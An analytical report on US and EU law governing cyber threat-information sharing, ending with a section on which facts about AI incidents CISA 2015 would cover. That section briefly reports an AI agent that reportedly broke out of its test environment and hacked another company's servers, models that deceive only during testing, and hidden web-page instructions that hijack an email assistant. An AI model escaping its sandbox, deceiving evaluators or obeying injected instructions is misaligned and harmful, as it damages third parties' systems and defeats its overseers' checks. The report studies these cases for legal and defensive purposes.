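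The safe harbor changes the decision only for a company whose own benefit from sharing falls between those two figures, such as one that expects to receive $5,200 worth of useful warnings from other members in return. If the lawyers feared a lawsuit costing millions, many more companies would fall into that range. The value of the protections therefore depends on how much legal risk companies believe they face, and that risk was probably small to begin with for ordinary technical indicators.

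Sharing groups can reduce free-riding by expecting every member to contribute, though members may then send low-value indicators to meet the requirement. The Congressional Research Service has raised the stronger option of Congress requiring some companies, such as security firms, cloud providers or hospitals, to share threat information. That would address free-riding directly, but it would abandon the voluntary approach Congress chose in 2015. Companies might also send only what the law required.

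A sender also has to trust the recipient. The act's limits on regulators help only if companies believe regulators will obey them. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that on December 7, 2026, the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and find ways to encourage voluntary sharing. The administration was worried that it did not know enough about growing threats, so eleven years of legal protection had evidently not given the government all the information it wanted.

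### What happened when the act lapsed

Congress has let CISA 2015 lapse twice. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, dates both lapses, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives matching dates from the cybersecurity agency's guidance.

| Date | What happened | Did the act protect new sharing afterwards? |
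|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original term ended as a government shutdown began | No |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived the act until January 30, 2026 | Yes |
| January 30, 2026 | The extension ran out during a partial shutdown | No |
| February 3, 2026 | A spending law renewed the act until September 30, 2026 | Yes |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending law moved the expiry to December 11, 2026 | Yes |

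On December 8, three days before the next expiry, the House introduced another stopgap bill that would fund the government through March 19, 2027, and extend the act again. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) described the bill as bipartisan. The bill still had to pass both chambers.

The six-week lapse in 2025 is a rough natural experiment. If the legal protections caused much of the sharing, it should have dropped in October and recovered after November 12. The lapse of three or four days in early 2026 was too short to reveal much, especially as it included a weekend.

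Other things changed at the same time. The first lapse began with a government shutdown, so a drop in sharing with federal agencies could have come from absent staff. Companies had also lost the protection that an advisory council, CIPAC, had provided for joint discussions between several companies and the government. According to the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), they did not know whether its planned replacement, ANCHOR, would offer the same protection. The cybersecurity agency was also sending out fewer alerts, which Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, attributed to cuts in staff and money.

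The alliance's member companies exchange threat intelligence with each other. In October 2026, Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more.

Daniel's view deserves some weight because he wants Congress to renew the act and so had good reason to report damage. But he was describing the whole year of lapses and short extensions, and he gave no counts for the six weeks without protection. His members had also already decided to share, so a temporary gap is less likely to deter them than to deter a hospital or a small bank whose lawyers have yet to approve its first agreement. Daniel can only guess how many such organizations stayed away.

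Other accounts of the lapse are less detailed. FDD recalled that experts had warned that sharing would cease. Some companies said they would continue, while others declined to answer. Companies may not have wanted to disclose that they had stopped, or that they were still sharing without protection. The warning proved wrong, however, at least among the alliance's members.

Industry groups argue that the lapses still threaten the speed of sharing. In a letter on November 1, 2026, 35 business associations, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked the leaders of the congressional armed services committees for a ten-year renewal. They wrote that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have little time to warn one another, and that sharing at the speed required "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides" (Starks, 2026, *Business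 groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

Daniel and the business groups could both be right. If a company used to send a malicious address within an hour but now waits a day for a lawyer's approval, the attackers may have abandoned the address before the warning arrives. The yearly total of addresses shared would look the same. A fair test would compare how much the same companies sent before, during and after the lapse, and how long each warning took. The inspector general's published counts end with 2024, and private groups do not appear to have released such figures.

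Experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability was a major reason organizations hesitated to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times' coverage of GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026). Long-term liability protection was one of the report's 16 policy options. The experts' concern fits Daniel's point about newcomers, since sharing information about AI is new for many organizations, but GAO did not measure how much sharing the uncertainty had prevented.

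A permanent expiry could do more harm than the two lapses did. In 2025 a company could reasonably expect Congress to restore the act, and it could keep using its existing agreements in the meantime. Without that expectation, its lawyers might insist on rewriting the agreements or ending the exchange. Before the first lapse, officials at the cybersecurity agency thought they would probably receive fewer indicators without the act. They planned to weigh that drop against the cost of running the automated system, about $1 million a month, though the agency had no immediate plans to close it.

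The Congressional Research Service went further in May 2026, warning that the private exchange of threat information, and even the market for cybersecurity services, might collapse without the act's explicit permissions. That seems unlikely, because companies exchanged warnings and hired security firms before 2015, and both practices continued during six weeks without the act. A slower decline is more plausible, in which existing groups continue but fewer companies join them and lawyers take longer to approve anything unusual.

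Repeated short renewals may have a similar effect even when the act is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that they make it hard for companies to plan long-term sharing, and advised companies to look for other legal grounds in case the act lapsed again. A company deciding whether to fund a sharing program has to consider whether it will still have the same protection in three months.

### Why Congress has not agreed on a longer renewal

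A long-term renewal has support from both parties, both chambers and the Trump administration. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Paul says he will support one only if Congress adopts his amendment, which would bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict what people say.

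Paul's complaint is about the cybersecurity agency and the FBI, not the terms on which companies share indicators. During the Biden administration, the agency tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, which Paul regards as government censorship. The administration denied that this work had restricted free speech and said it had ended.

Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the 2015 act with the agency that has the same initials. The act gives the agency no power to ask a platform to remove a post, and its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes activity that the First Amendment protects. Paul could answer that the agency receives the information companies share under the act, so a renewal is a natural time to limit what else the agency does. He also has more bargaining power over a bill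 that others urgently want than he would over a separate bill on speech. But his objection is not evidence that the sharing protections have failed.

Three bills would renew the act through 2035:

- Peters's first bill, which he introduced with Republican Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, would extend the act without changing it.
- Peters's second bill, from the 2025 shutdown, would also have applied the liability protections retroactively to the period when they had lapsed. It would have renamed the act the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act.
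- A bill from Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, would make selected changes and also give the act a new name. The committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but by October 2026 the full House had not taken it up.

Retroactive protection would help a company that kept sharing in October 2025 and now worries about a lawsuit. It would do less to encourage sharing during a future lapse, because a cautious lawyer cannot advise a client to rely on a law that Congress might pass later.

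Supporters have also tried to attach a renewal to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. In 2025 senators put a ten-year extension in an intelligence bill and then in the defense bill, but opponents blocked it. In July 2026 the House passed a defense bill with a ten-year extension. The Senate's version has no extension and failed a procedural vote that month. In their November letter, the 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision in the final bill.

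Democrats will take control of the Senate and the committee in 2027. Peters is retiring, and Matishak reported that Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who co-sponsored Peters's first bill, is expected to replace Paul as chair. If Congress passes the House's stopgap, the act would next expire in March, after the committee changes hands.

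## What does European law let companies share?

The European Union has no equivalent of CISA 2015. A company there that warns others about an attack must comply with ordinary data-protection and competition law. Two newer laws, one on cybersecurity and one on the financial sector, encourage sharing but leave those duties in place. Most technical warnings are lawful, but the sender must be able to justify any personal details it includes, and people can still sue it.

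Most of the difficulty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which took effect in May 2018. It governs personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. CISA 2015 makes a company remove only personal information that it knows about and that is unrelated to the threat, while the GDPR can apply even if the company does not know whose information it holds, and even if the information describes the attack. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the regulation's basic principles. People who suffer damage can also claim compensation.

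### When is an IP address personal data?

An internet provider can look up which subscriber was using an IP address at a particular time, but a website's owner usually cannot. In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a German man objected to federal government websites keeping records of his visits. Most of the sites logged every visitor's IP address, the time, the page requested and any search terms to prevent attacks and help prosecute the attackers. Breyer's IP addresses were dynamic, meaning they changed with each new connection, and only his internet provider could match them to his name.

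The court held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has a legal way to identify the visitor. German law did not allow the internet provider to give the operator the visitor's name directly, but after a cyberattack the operator could apparently contact the authorities, who could obtain the name from the provider and prosecute. The court considered this route sufficient, though it left the German judges to check the details of national law. An address would not be personal data if identifying its user were illegal, or took so much time, money and labor that the risk of identification was insignificant.

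An attack gives defenders a legal way to learn the name behind an IP address, so the addresses most worth sharing are also the most likely to be personal data. Some addresses still fall outside the definition, such as one that belongs to a company's server and reveals nothing about any individual. Cormack (2021), in *NISD2*, considered the broader argument that attackers' addresses are not personal data because attackers take care that even the police cannot link the addresses to them. Cormack, who advised the British education network Jisc on regulation, called this a quibble that could not give sharing a trustworthy legal basis. A sender seldom knows whether the police could trace a particular address, and many attacks come through the hijacked computers of people who would be easy to find.

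The Breyer judgment also helped defenders. On a strict reading, German law let a website keep visitors' data after a visit only for billing. The court ruled that national law could not automatically exclude every other reason, because an operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping its site running, which must be weighed against the visitors' rights. The case concerned storing IP addresses rather than sharing them, but the provision the court applied also covered the interests of anyone who receives the data, and the GDPR has a similar rule.

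### Can coded data stop being personal?

A company may pseudonymize a log before sharing it by replacing the names with codes and keeping the key to itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) explains when data treated this way falls outside data protection law. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the board could match to a name.

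Several people complained that the board had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. It argued that pseudonymized data always remain personal data because someone still holds the key. The Court of Justice rejected that argument, holding that the data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify the people concerned. But the board's duty to tell people about recipients depended on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected their comments, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could.

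The case involved a separate regulation for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's. In a case note, Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, drew out four conditions for treating pseudonymized data as non-personal in a recipient's hands:

- The sender has taken measures that stop anyone from linking the data to a person without the key.
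- The recipient cannot undo those measures.
- The recipient cannot identify the person by other means, such as comparing the data with its own records.
- The recipient does not pass the data to someone who could reasonably identify the person.

The last condition is the hardest for a sharing group to meet. Suppose a bank sends a center a log that replaces customers' names with codes but keeps their IP addresses. If a telephone company belongs to the center, it can match the addresses to its own subscribers. As Chiara reads the case law, the data then become personal even if the center did not know the member could do this. A center can reduce the risk by masking customers' IP addresses and making members promise not to identify anyone.

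Pseudonymization helps the sender less. The law firm Garrigues notes that a company holding the key must still comply with the GDPR in full, because it can identify everyone in the data. The bank in this example still needs a lawful reason to send the log, and it should tell customers in its privacy notice that security partners may receive their information.

The two judgments leave some doubt about whether an attacker's address is personal data for a company that receives it but has not been attacked. A victim can ask the police to trace the address, but a company that has only read a warning may have no grounds to. The address might therefore become personal data for that company only when the attacker targets it. A cautious recipient would not rely on this, because its own logs may already contain the address.

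### Taking a warning through the GDPR

If a warning contains personal data, the sender needs one of six lawful grounds for sharing it. Companies usually rely on legitimate interest, because an attacker will not consent and a legal obligation seldom covers voluntary sharing. To use this ground, a company must have a proper reason to share the data, sharing must be necessary for that reason, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

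Recital 49 of the GDPR makes it easy to show a proper reason for processing personal data. Recitals introduce a law and explain its purpose, but they are not binding. Recital 49, as reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, recognizes processing for network security as a legitimate interest if it is "strictly necessary and proportionate". It names public authorities, incident response teams, communications providers and security firms. Banks and hospitals are not on the list, but they can still rely on the general rule, since protecting their customers from fraud is plainly a proper reason. They can also count the benefit to the companies they warn.

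Whether sharing is necessary depends on what the recipient can do with the data. A network operator cannot block an address without knowing it, so sharing the address is necessary. A list of one bank's robbed customers does not help another bank recognize the attack. Cormack reports that the operators of MISP, a widely used sharing platform, found that defenders mostly want information about attacks, not victims. That makes compliance easier, because the details that would be hardest to justify sharing are often the least useful.

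The company must then weigh the sharing against the interests of the people concerned. An attacker has little claim to attack anonymously, but the address may belong to a family whose home router the attacker took over. If every bank blocks that address, the family may be unable to pay its bills online. Sharing the address with a closed group for a month is easier to justify than publishing it indefinitely. Cormack's earlier research found that security teams' habits already matched these requirements well, partly because careless sharing would alert the attackers. This finding is credible for established teams, but Cormack was arguing for more sharing, and the finding does not cover companies new to it.

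The GDPR also requires data minimization, so companies may use only the personal data they need for a purpose. By default, they must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people (EUR-Lex, 2016). Cormack cites legal scholar Stephanie von Maltzan's proposal for meeting these duties by design. A company would share only structured fields, mask identifiers from its own network, and mark each message with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels showing how far recipients may pass it on.

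People normally have a right to know that a company has obtained their data from someone else. If this right had no exceptions, a defender would have to tell attackers what it knew about them. Clare Sullivan and Eric Burger, whom Cormack discusses, saw this as a reason to use the public interest rather than legitimate interest as the legal basis. Cormack answered that the GDPR doesn't require notice when it would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, as warning an attacker clearly would. Cormack has the better argument for active attacks, but it is harder to use the exception to justify not notifying the owner of a hijacked computer, who might fix it if told.

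People can also object when a company relies on legitimate interest to use their data. The company must then stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override their rights, or needs the data for legal claims. It could easily show such grounds for an attacker's data, but not for the data of someone whose address it had listed by mistake. If a company corrects or erases data, it must tell every recipient unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A sharing group therefore needs a way to withdraw an indicator. Members that jointly decide how a shared platform uses personal data must also agree on who handles people's requests about their data, though a person can bring a request to any of them.

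Article 10 of the GDPR also bars private companies from processing data "relating to criminal convictions and offences" unless they do so under official control or EU or national law authorizes it with safeguards. This could cover a list of addresses labeled as belonging to bank fraudsters. However, the article does not mention suspicions, and a defender usually knows only that an address sent malicious traffic, not that its subscriber committed an offense. A company can reasonably argue that an address alone is outside the rule. It would have more trouble defending a profile that names a suspected hacker and lists the person's crimes, and should look for a national law that allows it to share one.

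Telephone, internet and email providers must also comply with the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 and the national laws that implement it, which protect the confidentiality of communications. Cormack expected a new ePrivacy regulation to let providers process communications data to protect any network, not just their own. The European Commission abandoned that draft in 2025, so providers must still check each country's rules before sharing the contents of customers' messages.

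### Sending a warning outside Europe

Attackers often hit several continents at once, but the GDPR adds further rules when personal data leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Cormack thought these rules suited threat sharing badly. Before 2018, a company could in some cases assess the risks of a transfer itself. The GDPR replaced that option with a list of narrower ones.

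One option resembles the legitimate-interest test but is much stricter. The transfer must not be repetitive, must concern only a limited number of people, and must serve a compelling interest of the sender. Threat sharing fits these conditions poorly, because automated feeds are repetitive by design and warnings mainly benefit others. The sender must also inform its data-protection authority. Cormack argued that if every security team did this for every warning sent abroad, notices about low-risk transfers would overwhelm the authorities.

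A company can instead sign standard contract clauses, approved by the Commission, that bind the recipient to European standards. Two large banks can manage this, but Cormack warned that the paperwork would probably exclude many of the volunteer groups that collect and analyze attack data.

Transfers are easiest to countries whose laws the Commission has found adequate. In 2023, after Cormack wrote, the Commission adopted an adequacy decision covering American organizations that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. This helps companies share with commercial security firms, but helps less with banks and nonprofit sharing centers, which generally cannot join because the framework depends on enforcement by US agencies that have little or no power over them.

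Suppose the bank whose customers fell for the fake login page is in France and wants to warn a Belgian rival and an American sharing center. The table applies the main steps to four things the bank might send.

| | Fingerprint of a malicious file | Attacker's IP address | Phishing sender's email address | The bank's full log for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it personal data? | Normally not | Often | Usually, if it belongs to a person | Yes |
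| Does legitimate interest cover sharing it? | No lawful ground needed | Usually | Usually | Very unlikely |
| What should the bank leave out? | Nothing | Any link to an innocent customer | Names of the people who received the email | Everything except the attackers' entries |
| Could the rule on offenses apply? | No | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, to the attackers' entries |
| Can it go to the American center? | Yes | With a transfer ground | With a transfer ground | Only as an extract, with a transfer ground |

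A fingerprint describes a file and normally has no connection to any person. The fingerprint of a customer's letter could be an exception, because anyone with a copy of the letter could compute the same fingerprint and link it to the customer. If the email address comes from a hijacked mailbox, the bank can still share it but should say that the owner may be a victim.

### What NIS2 and DORA permit

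The second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) sets security duties for organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. EU countries had to write it into national law by October 2024. Article 29 requires those countries to ensure that these organizations can voluntarily exchange information on threats, near misses, vulnerabilities, attack methods and indicators. The exchange must aim to prevent or handle incidents, or otherwise improve security. It takes place within communities that have agreed on how to protect sensitive material. Members must tell the authorities when they join or leave.

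The Commission's 2020 draft covered only exchanges between regulated organizations. Cormack objected that this left out software makers, researchers and informal groups that form around a particular threat. The final text partly addresses this objection by including other organizations "where relevant".

The draft's recitals were also more helpful to companies because they stated that processing personal data for security, expressly including the exchange of threat information, "should" constitute a legitimate interest. The final version states only that such processing "could" be necessary for legitimate interests. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, likewise advises that these organizations' security work "may" rest on a legal obligation or on legitimate interest. A company can cite NIS2 to support its decision to share, but it still has to carry out the balancing test.

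Article 45 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) similarly lets banks, insurers and other financial companies exchange threat information within trusted communities to strengthen their defenses. The act has applied to them since January 2025. Their sharing arrangements must protect business secrets, comply with the GDPR, respect competition guidelines and set conditions for joining. Where appropriate, the arrangements must also explain how public authorities and technology suppliers can take part. Each company must notify its supervisor once its membership is confirmed. DORA applies directly in every EU country, so financial companies face less national variation than under NIS2.

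Neither article overrides other laws the way CISA 2015 does, so companies sharing information must still comply with the GDPR. If the French bank carelessly sent a customer's name to its rival, the customer could seek compensation, and the bank could not use DORA to have the claim dismissed.

NIS2 gives some protection to companies that report to the authorities. Reporting an incident must not in itself increase a company's liability, and a voluntary report must not create duties the company would not otherwise have had. These rules do not cover a warning to a competitor. They protect only the act of reporting, so a regulator can still penalize the poor security that led to the incident.

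National governments could reduce some of the burden but could not create an American-style bar on lawsuits alone. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict certain rights, including the rights to notice and to object, where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent crime or protect public security. It does not let countries remove the requirement for a lawful ground to process data, the rules on foreign transfers or the right to compensation. The EU would have to amend the GDPR to do that, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights would limit how far it could go, because the Charter protects personal data and access to a court.

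### Competition law

EU competition law has no exemption for threat sharing either. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The law is strictest about commercially sensitive information. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks that had told one another their loan terms, the Court of Justice held that exchanging confidential pricing plans can be unlawful without proof that it affected customers.

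A malicious address or a detection rule does not reveal that kind of plan. An exchange limited to such material is therefore very unlikely to break EU law, for much the same reasons the American agencies gave in 2014. The payroll companies that swapped next year's security budgets and launch dates would face legal trouble in both the EU and the United States. If an exchange does restrict competition, the companies can defend it by showing that it produces benefits, consumers get a fair share of them, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains.

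Companies normally have to make this assessment themselves. The Commission explains how it analyzes information exchanges in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and it can issue an informal guidance letter on a novel question. Like an American business review letter, a guidance letter does not bind the courts.

### How much sharing has data protection prevented?

The best-known evidence of harm comes from WHOIS, the public directory of internet domain names. Before 2018, anyone could look up the name, postal address, email address and telephone number a person gave when registering a domain. Investigators who found one fake banking site could search for other sites registered with the same details. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names, let domain registration companies hide most of this information.

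In 2021 the Anti-Phishing Working Group and another industry association, M3AAWG, published a survey of people who used the directory to fight online abuse. About two-thirds of the 277 respondents said they had become less able to detect malicious domains, and 70% said they could no longer deal with threats in time. Respondents could request hidden details case by case, but this was slow and often produced nothing useful.

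The survey is good evidence that investigators lost a tool they valued, but weaker evidence of how much crime resulted, because it recorded opinions and the people most frustrated by the change had the most reason to respond. Criminals had also often registered domains with false details, although a false email address could still link several sites if they reused it.

The GDPR did not require all of this secrecy. It protects individuals, not companies, but many registration firms hid the records of both because separating them took effort and mistakes could be expensive. Some of the change was justified, because the old directory had exposed the home addresses of ordinary website owners to spammers and stalkers.

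NIS2 is meant to restore some access. Registries and registration firms must collect accurate details, publish those that are not personal data, and respond within 72 hours to justified requests from people with a legitimate need. When the Commission proposed these rules, the EDPS (2021) asked for the law to define their scope and conditions clearly, but did not call for their removal. It also wanted limits on the personal data that incident response teams could process when scanning other people's networks.

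There is less evidence about warnings between companies. DORA's recitals state that uncertainty over data protection, competition and liability seemed to have inhibited sharing in the financial sector, and that companies had withheld useful information because they were unsure what they could share. The recitals give no figures for either effect.

Data-protection authorities generally reply that the law allows proportionate sharing. In guidelines issued for consultation in 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, recognized that network security can be a legitimate interest. The board's predecessor had already accepted that companies need not tell people they are processing their data when doing so would defeat the purpose of the processing. Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, and its regulator has gone further, listing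 as a common misconception the belief that data-protection law prevents sharing. EU authorities do not appear to have told companies as plainly that their caution about threat data is misplaced.

The authorities are right about fingerprints, and largely right about attackers' addresses that stay within Europe. Companies have better reasons to be cautious about automated transfers to other continents, for which the law offers no convenient route, and about logs full of customers' details. The authorities have also added to the uncertainty. In the Single Resolution Board case, the European Data Protection Board backed the EDPS, which argued that coded data always remains personal. If the court had accepted that argument, every recipient of coded data would have had to treat it as personal.

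### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The Commission presented it as a way to simplify the rules and make European business more competitive, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Two of the proposed changes matter for threat sharing.

The Commission wanted to add a version of the Single Resolution Board ruling to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organization that could not identify the person with means it was reasonably likely to use, and it would not become personal for that organization "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person. This would have removed the hardest of Chiara's four conditions. A sharing center could have handled coded logs without worrying that one of its members might recognize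 somebody, though the company that held the key would have gained much less.

Civil society groups and some scholars objected that the change would weaken protection, partly because recipients would have less reason to prevent later identification. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board opposed the change in a joint opinion. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski as saying that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

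The member governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have rejected the new definition. A leaked compromise text dated February 20, 2026, had already removed it, IAPP (2026) reported. The digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv called the retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. The governments announced their final negotiating position on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the existing definition but adds wording to clarify pseudonymization and when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The added wording could still help companies that share coded data, depending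 on the final text.

The second change concerns compulsory reports. A European bank that suffers a serious attack may have to notify its financial supervisor under DORA and its data-protection authority under the GDPR, with different forms and deadlines. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* notes that the Commission proposed a single reporting point for cybersecurity and data incidents. The governments prefer one entry point in each country, with a central EU point only for information. Their version would save less work for a company that has to report the same attack in several countries, although it includes provisions on cross-border notification. Both versions could give security staff more time to write voluntary warnings, but they would not change what a company may tell its rivals.

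The European Parliament must agree on its own position before it can begin negotiating a final text with the governments. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy alone, which the privacy campaign group noyb analyzed in *Ranking* (2026). The Parliament's internal talks have since paused because of divisions within its largest group, the center-right European People's Party, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* (December 7, 2026).

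## Which facts about an AI incident would the existing US protections cover?

CISA 2015 does not mention artificial intelligence, but AI developers can use it on the same terms as any other company. The computers that run a model are an information system. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are information stored on that system.

An AI incident is an event, or a near miss, in which someone attacks, steals or misuses an AI system, or the system behaves harmfully. The act covers facts about an AI incident if they describe a threat to a computer system or the information on it. It generally does not cover facts about other dangers, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

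No court appears to have applied the act's definitions to an AI incident, so the conclusions below rest on its text. They also assume that the developer meets the act's other conditions, such as removing unrelated personal information.

| AI incident | Do the definitions cover it? | What the developer could share under the act | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | How the thief got in and what the thief took | The developer's business plans for the model |
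| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's system | Yes | The agent's route, its commands and the flaws it used | Most of the developer's internal decisions about the test |
| A prompt defeats a model's safeguards | Partly | Prompts that expose data, hijack an agent or produce hacking help | Prompts that produce only other forbidden answers |
| A competitor distills a model through ordinary accounts | Uncertain | False identities, disguised locations and tricks for extracting hidden information | Heavy use by a customer who hides nothing |
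| A model behaves deceptively, but only in testing | Usually not | Deception that could defeat a control protecting a computer system | Other lies and concealment |
| A user seeks help with a biological weapon | No | Any separate attack on a computer system | The request and the user's apparent plans |

### Stolen weights

Copying model weights over a network without permission harms the confidentiality of information on the developer's system, so it fits the definitions easily. The developer could give a rival the thief's IP address, the method of entry and a rule for detecting that method. It could also say which model the thief copied, because an indicator can include a description of what attackers took. A fingerprint of the weights file would help a cloud company recognize an exact copy on its servers, though the thief could defeat that check by changing a single number in the file.

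An employee who copies the weights for a competitor is also a threat under the act, even if the developer allowed the employee to open the files, because it did not allow the employee to give them away. The warning can name the employee if the name relates directly to the threat. Carrying a disk out of a data center is less clearly covered, because the act requires an action "on or through an information system".

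The bar on lawsuits protects a developer for telling others about the theft, but not from liability for the harm the theft causes. If criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer for warning its rivals, but could still sue it for guarding the weights badly.

### When the developer's own model is the intruder

During an evaluation by OpenAI, one of its models hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Congress presumably had human attackers in mind when it passed the act, but the act's definition of a threat refers only to an "action" that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm a system. A computer worm is a threat even when it spreads without further orders from its author. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries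 out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can also be a threat. The developer's permission to run a test does not authorize the agent to enter someone else's servers.

The act's protections are not limited to victims, so both companies can share what they know. The developer could describe the agent's commands, the addresses it used and the flaws it exploited in the other company's software. It could also describe the weakness that let the agent out of its test environment, because an environment that keeps an agent away from other systems is a control that protects those systems.

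The developer still gets less protection from the act than the victim does. The victim can sue the developer over the intrusion, because the act's bar on lawsuits covers only the warning. The act also bans regulators from using shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", but a regulator could argue that breaking into a server was not lawful. Prosecutors may use indicators to investigate computer intrusion, so they could use the developer's warning to investigate the developer. They would generally have to prove intent, which would be difficult if the agent left the test against the developer's wishes.

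The act also does not let the developer's engineers enter the victim's system without the victim's consent, even to undo what their own agent did.

Other developers would want to know why the company gave the agent so much access and whether anyone ignored a warning. These are also the facts a plaintiff would most want, but they rarely qualify as indicators because a defender can usually recognize and block the attack without them.

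### Prompts that defeat safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Whether it counts as an indicator depends largely on whether the safeguard it bypasses is a "security control", which the U.S. Code defines as controls that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a computer system or its information.

Some AI safeguards are plainly security controls. For example, if an AI assistant can read a company's email, its safeguards should stop it from forwarding messages to a stranger. An attacker might defeat them with instructions hidden in a web page that the assistant reads. The hidden text is a method of defeating a security control, so the developer can share it.

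A safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus protects people outside the system. An attacker who defeats it has not altered the model, exposed anyone's data or interrupted the service. A developer could still argue that the attacker harmed the system's integrity by making it do something its owner has forbidden. The exclusion for violations of consumer terms of service further weakens this argument, since a person who coaxes a forbidden answer out of a consumer chatbot may have violated only those terms.

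The argument is stronger if the same prompt also makes the model write malware. The act covers threats to any information system, so a developer can share a prompt that helps attackers break into other companies' computers. Many jailbreaks work on several subjects, and the act does not require cybersecurity to be the sender's only purpose. A developer worried mainly about biological viruses could therefore often protect its warning by showing that the prompt also makes the model help with hacking and that the recipients will use the warning to prevent attacks on computers.

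The cybersecurity agency has encouraged companies to rely on the act for AI, but has not resolved these questions. In a fact sheet (2025), the agency told companies that the act's protections support work on "AI cybersecurity issues" through its public-private collaborative. But *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on the act, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI.

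### Distillation through ordinary accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and often legitimate, but developers object when competitors use it to copy their models. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many providers so that none would see the whole campaign. Developers could see more of it by comparing records.

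CISA 2015 creates two problems for them. The first is that it excludes any action that "solely involves" a violation of consumer terms of service. The terms for a business that connects its software to a model are probably not consumer terms, but those for a monthly chatbot subscription may be. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

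Even if the exclusion does not apply, distillation may not count as a threat. A threat must involve an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its information, and a distiller mostly collects answers that the developer sells to anyone with an account. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar point about trade secrets, which the law protects only if their owner makes reasonable efforts to keep them secret.

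Some campaigns avoid both problems. Suppose one company opens 500 accounts under false names, hides its location to get around a ban on its country, and tricks the model into revealing reasoning that the developer conceals from customers. That company has done more than break the developer's terms, and the hidden reasoning is confidential. Suppose a second company opens one business account in its own name and asks ten million ordinary questions. The act probably covers a warning about the first company but not one about the second, even if the second builds an equally good copy of the model.

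The three agencies call the campaigns a way of gaining "unauthorized access" and advise developers to compare activity across model providers and cloud platforms. A developer could cite that advice to show that it shared information for a cybersecurity purpose. But the advice does not amend the act, and a court need not accept the agencies' description.

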